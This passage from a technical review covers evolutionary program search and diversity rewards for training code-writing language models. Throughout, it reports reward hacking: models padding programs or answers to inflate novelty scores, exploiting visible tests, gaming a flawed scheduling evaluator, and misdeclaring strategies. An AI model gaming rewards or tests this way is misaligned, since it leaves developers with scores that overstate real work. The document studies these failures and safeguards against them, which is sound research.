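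Which system looked best depended on the number of runs. On a task about sending data to many cloud regions, the order changed completely (scores in thousandths, higher is better):

| System | One run | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

The same could happen with novelty measures. A search that keeps odd programs may do worse in a typical run but occasionally find something much better, and a test with one to three runs would probably miss that.

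On circle packing, OpenEvolve's expected score rose from 2.547 for one run to 2.623 for the best of 40. This gain of 0.076 came from repetition alone, and it is larger than either gain that Zhang and Lu reported for BehaveSim on this problem (0.003 and 0.054). The language models and budgets differed, but the comparison roughly indicates how much luck can affect scores.

AdaEvolve did best on a transaction-scheduling task with only 40 iterations per run, so the last 160 iterations of a 200-iteration run would have been better used for new runs. A filter tested only at 200 iterations might look useless because the search had already stopped improving, or look helpful only because it kept the search improving for longer.

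More runs also exposed a flaw in the evaluator for the scheduling task, which never checked whether a program had scheduled all 100 transactions. In two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, the model found a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277 instead of the usual 4,000 to 5,000. A behavioral measure would rate such a program as highly novel because its outputs are unlike those of any valid scheduler, so validity checks have to come before novelty scoring.

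High scores can mislead even without an outright exploit. In one programming contest that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, ShinkaEvolve's score on the public tests rose during the search, but its final program did much worse than the starting program on the hidden tests.

### What each measure costs

A syntactic filter can save an evaluation because it needs only the code. Suppose a proposal takes $c_p$ seconds, an evaluation takes $c_e$, and a share $r$ of proposals are copies. The average time per new program is

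$$\frac{c_p + c_e}{1-r} \;\text{ without a filter, and }\; \frac{c_p}{1-r} + c_e \;\text{ with a perfect one.}$$

The filter therefore saves $c_e\,r/(1-r)$ seconds per new program. In Poudel and colleagues' cache search, a proposal took 30 seconds and an evaluation at least 360. With those timings, if 30% of proposals were copies, a perfect filter would cut the time per new program from 557 seconds to 403. If an evaluation took only one second, the filter would save less than half a second out of 44, probably too little to justify the risk of losing a good program.

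Filters make mistakes, but a filter can wrongly reject many new programs and still save time. If the filter in the first example also rejected 30% of the new programs, the search would need more proposals, and each new program it evaluated would take 421 seconds, still much less than 557. The bigger problem is that the mistakes aren't random. A syntactic filter is most likely to reject small edits, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a search progresses mainly through steady small improvements.

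A behavioral measure requires running the program, but the evaluator usually does that anyway to get a score, so saving the outputs adds almost no overhead. Saving trajectories adds a little more, and so does comparing them. For routes through 50 cities on five maps, comparing one new program with 2,000 archived ones requires filling in about 50 million table entries, which takes compiled code around a second.

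A search usually has to evaluate a program before it can compare the program's behavior with that of others, which is too late to avoid the evaluation. Behavior is therefore better suited to deciding where a program belongs in the archive and which programs appear together in a prompt. It can also be used to skip full evaluations if the search first runs each program on a few small inputs, as in AutoML-Zero's equivalence check.

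Tuning numbers separately also takes time. At six minutes per evaluation, the 24 settings that Pelleriti and colleagues tried would take 2.4 hours for each program. Another 50 rounds of ordinary search would take about 5.4 hours. Tuning is therefore reasonable for a few promising programs with different structures, but it would take too long to tune every program that enters the archive.

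## Novelty measures as training rewards

A novelty filter selects from programs that the model would have written anyway. When a novelty measure is part of the reward, training makes the model write more programs that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

### How a rare flaw becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose 1% of a model's programs contain padding that raises their score, and each round of training raises the odds of padding by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds have grown 117-fold, and 54% of the programs contain padding. If the same flawed measure were used only to filter the programs, the model would still write padding in just 1% of them.

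Rewards for passing tests can already lead models to exploit the tests instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B exploited the visible tests on HumanEval problems at a rate of 0.03 before reinforcement learning and 0.17 afterward, although the training used a different task.

### Correctness plus diversity

Most diversity rewards compare the programs that a model writes for the same problem, so they need no archive. For a group of $n$ programs, the basic form is

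$$R(y_i) = c(y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{dist}(y_i, y_j)$$

where $c(y_i)$ is 1 if program $y_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts.

Many researchers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which calculates each program's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the program's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

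Suppose a model answers the routing task with the base program twice, the padded program once and outward once. All four return valid routes, so all count as correct. With token distance and $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are:

| Program | Distances to the other three | Mean | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (both copies) | 0, 0.226, 0.069 | 0.098 | 1.098 | −0.78 |
| Padded | 0.226, 0.226, 0.280 | 0.244 | 1.244 | +1.66 |
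| Outward | 0.069, 0.069, 0.280 | 0.139 | 1.139 | −0.09 |

Training on this group teaches the model to pad. It even makes outward, the only program with a new rule, slightly less likely.

A smaller $\lambda$ would not help here. When every program in a group is correct, subtracting the mean removes the correctness term, and the division cancels $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ limits the damage only in groups with both correct and incorrect programs.

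### A reward based on JPlag

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) built a diversity reward on JPlag, the plagiarism detector that matches runs of token types. They considered a user who has a model write $k$ programs and needs only one that works; pass@k is the chance that at least one passes the tests. Training on correctness alone tended to make programs more alike. Compared with the models before this training, JPlag diversity fell on 57% of prompts and rose on 36%.

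Their diversity term $D(Y)$ is 1 minus the mean JPlag similarity between all pairs in the group $Y$. Each program's credit is the amount by which $D$ would drop without it, which works out to

$$D(Y) - D(Y_{-i}) = \frac{2}{n}\left(\bar{d}_i - D(Y_{-i})\right)$$

Here $Y_{-i}$ is the group without program $i$, and $\bar{d}_i$ is the program's mean distance to the others. With 32 programs per group, this credit lies between −1/16 and 1/16. Correct programs got a score of 1 and incorrect ones −1. The largest weight Le Bronnec and colleagues tried was 6, so diversity could shift a program's score by at most 0.375. An unusual incorrect program therefore can't outscore a correct one, unless later scaling changes the balance between diversity and correctness.

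They trained three models on MBPP, a set of short beginners' tasks, and on two sets of competition problems, then sampled 200 programs per test problem. The table gives Pass@10 in percent. Its middle column shows the better of two rewards that target Pass@k directly. Both rewards credit a correct program only to the extent that the group would have failed without it.

| Model and benchmark | Correctness only | Better Pass@k reward | Correctness and JPlag |
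|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 82.4 | 87.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Code-Contest | 31.5 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, TACO-Cobalt | 39.8 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 88.0 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Contest | 33.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO-Cobalt | 48.2 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, MBPP | 84.1 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, Code-Contest | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Olmo3-7B, TACO-Cobalt | 45.5 | 44.1 | 46.5 |

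The JPlag reward came first in eight of the nine cases, though some leads were small. Five repeat runs with Qwen3-4B support the gains. On TACO-Cobalt, for example, Pass@10 averaged 46.7 with the JPlag reward and 40.8 with a correctness-only reward, with standard deviations below 1.5.

The two Pass@k rewards also made programs more varied on most prompts, although neither measures distance. Leaving distance out is an advantage because a model can't raise the reward by padding programs to inflate the distance between them.

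### Other diversity rewards, and diversity alone

Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried simpler rewards with Qwen3-4B on MBPP. The entropy reward favors less predictable token choices, the Vendi reward uses code embeddings, and the 1-gram reward counts the single tokens two programs share.

| Added to correctness | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1 | 85.3 | 90.5 | 0.301 |
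| Entropy | 74.3 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 0.302 |
| Vendi score | 76.3 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 0.285 |
| 1-grams | 86.5 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 0.457 |
| JPlag | 93.2 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 0.822 |

The JPlag reward did best, raising Pass@10 by 13.6 points, but the crude 1-gram reward raised it by 11.0. The Vendi reward did not raise even the Vendi score (1.19, compared with 1.21 without it). Embeddings of programs for the same task lie close together, so the differences between them may have been too small to guide training.

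JPlag's lead over 1-grams is less certain than it appears in the table. Its Pass@1 had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across the five repeat runs, which is larger than the 6.7-point gap. The JPlag model may also have trained for longer than the others, because Le Bronnec and colleagues describe these experiments as shorter than the main one but report identical JPlag figures for both.

Another run removed the correctness term and rewarded only JPlag diversity. Measured diversity rose rapidly, and the share of working programs collapsed. JPlag similarity doesn't depend on whether a program works, and there are far more ways to write a broken program than a correct one.

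### Why a reward open to inflation still helped

Padded copies can crowd an archive, but these experiments only required a program to pass its tests, which a correct program still does after padding. Padding therefore wasted some of the reward but did not lower Pass@k.

Some of the variety that JPlag detects is clearly real. One MBPP problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total. Programs in three different JPlag clusters solved it with a growing set of reachable sums, a table of true and false values, and recursion, respectively.

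But some of the variety is probably superficial. With Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the mean distance between correct programs reached 0.92, and the programs were spread over the equivalent of 81 equally large clusters, up from 17 with correctness-only training. MBPP consists of beginners' tasks, and few of those have 81 substantially different solutions.

Le Bronnec and colleagues found no general increase in program length and take this as evidence against trivial padding, but a little padding in the right places is enough to raise the measured distance. They set JPlag to ignore matches shorter than five tokens. Suppose a program has 12 JPlag tokens, and a copy adds one useless statement after the fourth token and another after the eighth. The copy then shares only runs of four tokens with the original, which JPlag ignores, so the distance rises from 0 to 1. If each statement adds one token, the copy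 is only 17% longer. Restructuring a loop can have a similar effect without adding length.

The most likely reason for the gains is that repetition was the bigger problem. Correctness-only training reinforces whichever solution already works most often, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Even a crude penalty on repetition keeps it trying alternatives, and the correctness term then reinforces the ones that work. Adding randomness alone helped much less. When Le Bronnec and colleagues doubled the sampling temperature of the correctness-only model, its Pass@100 reached 92.4, compared with 99.3 for the model trained with the JPlag reward at normal temperature.

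### Padding in written answers

Two experiments with math problems show more clearly how a model can exploit a diversity reward. They concern written reasoning rather than programs or archives, so they provide evidence about reward design but not about distances between programs.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method called DIVER in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. One version rewards low BLEU overlap with the other answers in the group. Another rewards the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others. When all answers could earn the diversity reward, they grew much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty reduced the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Limiting the reward to correct answers solved both problems.

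As further safeguards, DIVER caps the diversity reward and lowers the weight $\lambda$ as training goes on. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the added reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. But in their derivation, the bonus for a whole answer is essentially its final diversity, so the more unusual of two correct answers scores higher. The proof is therefore not a good reason to skip the practical safeguards.

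A correctness gate, which limits the diversity reward to correct answers, doesn't always stop padding. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for correct final answers with one for varied embeddings. Their model learned to solve the problem first and then add unrelated text. After correctly answering a problem about gold and silver coins, it went on to a question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. This response would have passed a correctness gate because its answer to the original problem was correct.

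Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, but the model still padded its responses. After correctly adding up the length of Bobby's lunches and breaks, for example, it wrote a new problem about Bobby's dog. The padding stopped only when a separate reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer. DIVER's cap and falling weight may explain why Hu and colleagues didn't run into the same problem with correct answers.

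Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in the mean pairwise distance, which JPlag diversity uses too. A model can get a high mean distance by alternating between two very different answers. They asked a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After training without a diversity reward, it chose Tokyo 97 times. After training with a reward for mean distance, it chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times.

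Their remedy is to reward $\ln\det(K + I)$, where $K$ is the table of similarities and $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The next table applies both formulas to four programs:

| Four programs | Mean distance | $\ln\det(K+I)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of identical programs, with similarity 0 between the pairs | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| Four different programs, every pair at similarity 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.57 |

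Mean distance gives the two pairs of copies a higher score than the four different programs, while the determinant does the reverse. With the determinant reward, the model recommended 11 cities instead of four. The determinant reward does not penalize padded copies that are far from each other.

### Rewarding strategies and running times

Rewarding distinct outputs is useless when each input has only one right answer. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward two other kinds of difference among correct programs for optimization problems.

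The first is strategy. Each program declares whether it calls a standard solver, uses an exact algorithm written for the problem, or searches heuristically. If a share $p_s$ of the $N$ correct programs uses strategy $s$, each of them earns

$$-\frac{\ln p_s}{\ln N}$$

Suppose six of eight correct programs call a solver, one uses an exact algorithm, and one searches heuristically. The six earn 0.14 each, and the other two earn 1.00 each. Programs also earn more if few others with the same strategy take about as long to run.

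They trained Qwen3-4B with and without these rewards and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

| Diversity reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| Strategy only | 44.0% | 61.5% |
| Running time only | 44.4% | 59.0% |
| Both | 45.6% | 62.3% |

The gain within eight attempts is more convincing than the single-attempt gain because every weighting that included strategy scored at least 60.9%. For single attempts, changing the weights moved the average by up to 2.6 points with no clear pattern, so much of the 3.0-point gain could be chance.

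Without a check, a model could earn the strategy reward by declaring a rare strategy and writing an ordinary program. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore compare the declaration with the response, and a program that fails the check earns no diversity reward. But a response passes as heuristic search if it contains at least one typical keyword, such as "2-opt", and no solver call. The keyword can be in the explanation, so an exact algorithm with a misleading description could pass.

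Running time is just as easy to change, since a program can do useless work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that their reward didn't lead to slow programs. The reward applies only to correct programs and favors rare running times rather than long ones.

### Comparing with earlier programs

Rewarding novelty within a group doesn't discourage a model from repeating ideas from earlier groups. A program search needs novelty relative to its archive, and two experiments come closer to rewarding that.

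In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both invent and solve programming tasks. Its prompts included earlier programs as examples. In one trial, the model received a higher reward for new programs with a larger average code edit distance from these examples. In another, it received a higher reward for rare input-output pairs. Neither reward changed performance significantly, but Zhao and colleagues give no figures for these trials, so either could have had a small positive or negative effect. The rewards may have added little because the prompts already asked for tasks unlike the examples.

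In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) had more success with a reward that compares results instead of code. Their models write circuit designs, which should use little power, run fast and take up little space. These goals conflict, so a designer wants a set of good trade-offs. The prompt lists earlier circuits with their measurements, and the model proposes another. The new circuit earns 0 if it fails its tests, and otherwise 1 plus its hypervolume contribution, which measures how much it adds to the set of trade-offs.

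With two goals, hypervolume is an area. A set containing one circuit that scores 1.0 for speed and 1.0 for compactness covers an area of 1.00.

| New circuit | Area covered together | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 1.5, compactness 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0 |
| Speed 0.9, compactness 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 |

Renaming a signal or adding a comment earns no extra reward, because neither improves the circuit. Nor does an odd design that is worse in every respect. The reward therefore avoids the main weakness of output distances, which count arbitrary changes as novelty.

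Takeshita and colleagues tested the reward on 45 problems. After ten circuits per problem, the models had covered these shares of the hypervolume of the best trade-offs found by any method:

| Extra training reward | VeriReason-3B | CodeV-R1-Distil-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| Passing tests | 19.2% | 33.5% |
| Passing tests and one combined quality score | 21.6% | 32.0% |
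| Passing tests and hypervolume contribution | 32.4% | 43.2% |

With either of the two middle rewards, models often produced only one distinct circuit in a series. The prompt already contained circuits that had passed, so copying one was the safest way to earn the reward again. Anyone who trains a model on prompts from a program archive and rewards only the score could see the same copying. A penalty for repetition greatly reduced the copying but didn't match the hypervolume reward.

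The experiment used only 78 training problems. The 3B model's gain of 13.3 points over no extra training has a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 24.8. When Takeshita and colleagues pooled circuits from 30 series, the 7B model without extra training caught up with the trained version, so the reward may mainly make the search more efficient.

### Choosing safeguards

Each safeguard blocks some ways of inflating a diversity reward and leaves others open:

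| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | broken programs that earn credit for being different | padded correct programs |
| Length control | long padding | short scattered padding, renaming, restructuring |
| Standard form | renaming and dead code | restructured loops, code that has no effect only on some data |
| Hidden test inputs | programs that treat the visible tests as special cases | any rewrite that preserves behavior |
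| Separate audit measure | nothing by itself, but can reveal inflation | tricks that inflate both measures |

A correctness gate, which gives the diversity reward only to programs that pass the tests, is the obvious first step because it needs only the test results that training already uses. But a program that exploits a weak test also passes the gate, and it may receive a high diversity reward because it differs from genuine solutions. Hidden test inputs make such exploits harder, especially if the inputs change during training.

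Length control is less reliable, because a penalty strong enough to prevent all padding would also discourage longer algorithms, such as a route-planning program that adds local search.

Standard forms target the cause more directly. In the group of four route programs, a standard form removes the padding, so the padded program's advantage falls from +1.66 to −0.58, while the advantage of the program `outward` rises from −0.09 to +1.73. The JPlag settings that Le Bronnec and colleagues list don't include the dead-code removal that JPlag's developers have added, so a natural next test would be to combine those settings with dead-code removal.

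Some tasks don't allow a correctness gate. *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) trained a model to predict the programs that particular students would write, including their mistakes. Its diversity reward is 1 minus a program's highest CodeBLEU similarity to any other program in the group. A second reward favors similarity to the student's real program, and a third favors making the same errors. Padding would make a program less like the student's, so the similarity reward probably discourages it.

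Duan and colleagues also checked the result with embeddings from a model not used in the reward. On Python programs, the mean embedding distance was 0.298 with the diversity reward and 0.260 without it. The predicted programs also covered more of the errors students made, which is better evidence of useful variety than either distance.

An audit measure should have different weaknesses from the reward. Le Bronnec and colleagues report 1-gram diversity and the Vendi score alongside JPlag diversity, and all three usually rose together. But renaming and padding inflate 1-gram diversity, and dead code also changes embeddings, so these checks can't rule out superficial changes. Comparing solution trajectories, or having a person read a few dozen pairs of programs, would be more informative. The audit measure also must not be used to choose which version of the model to keep, because choosing the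 version with the highest value favors whatever inflates that measure.
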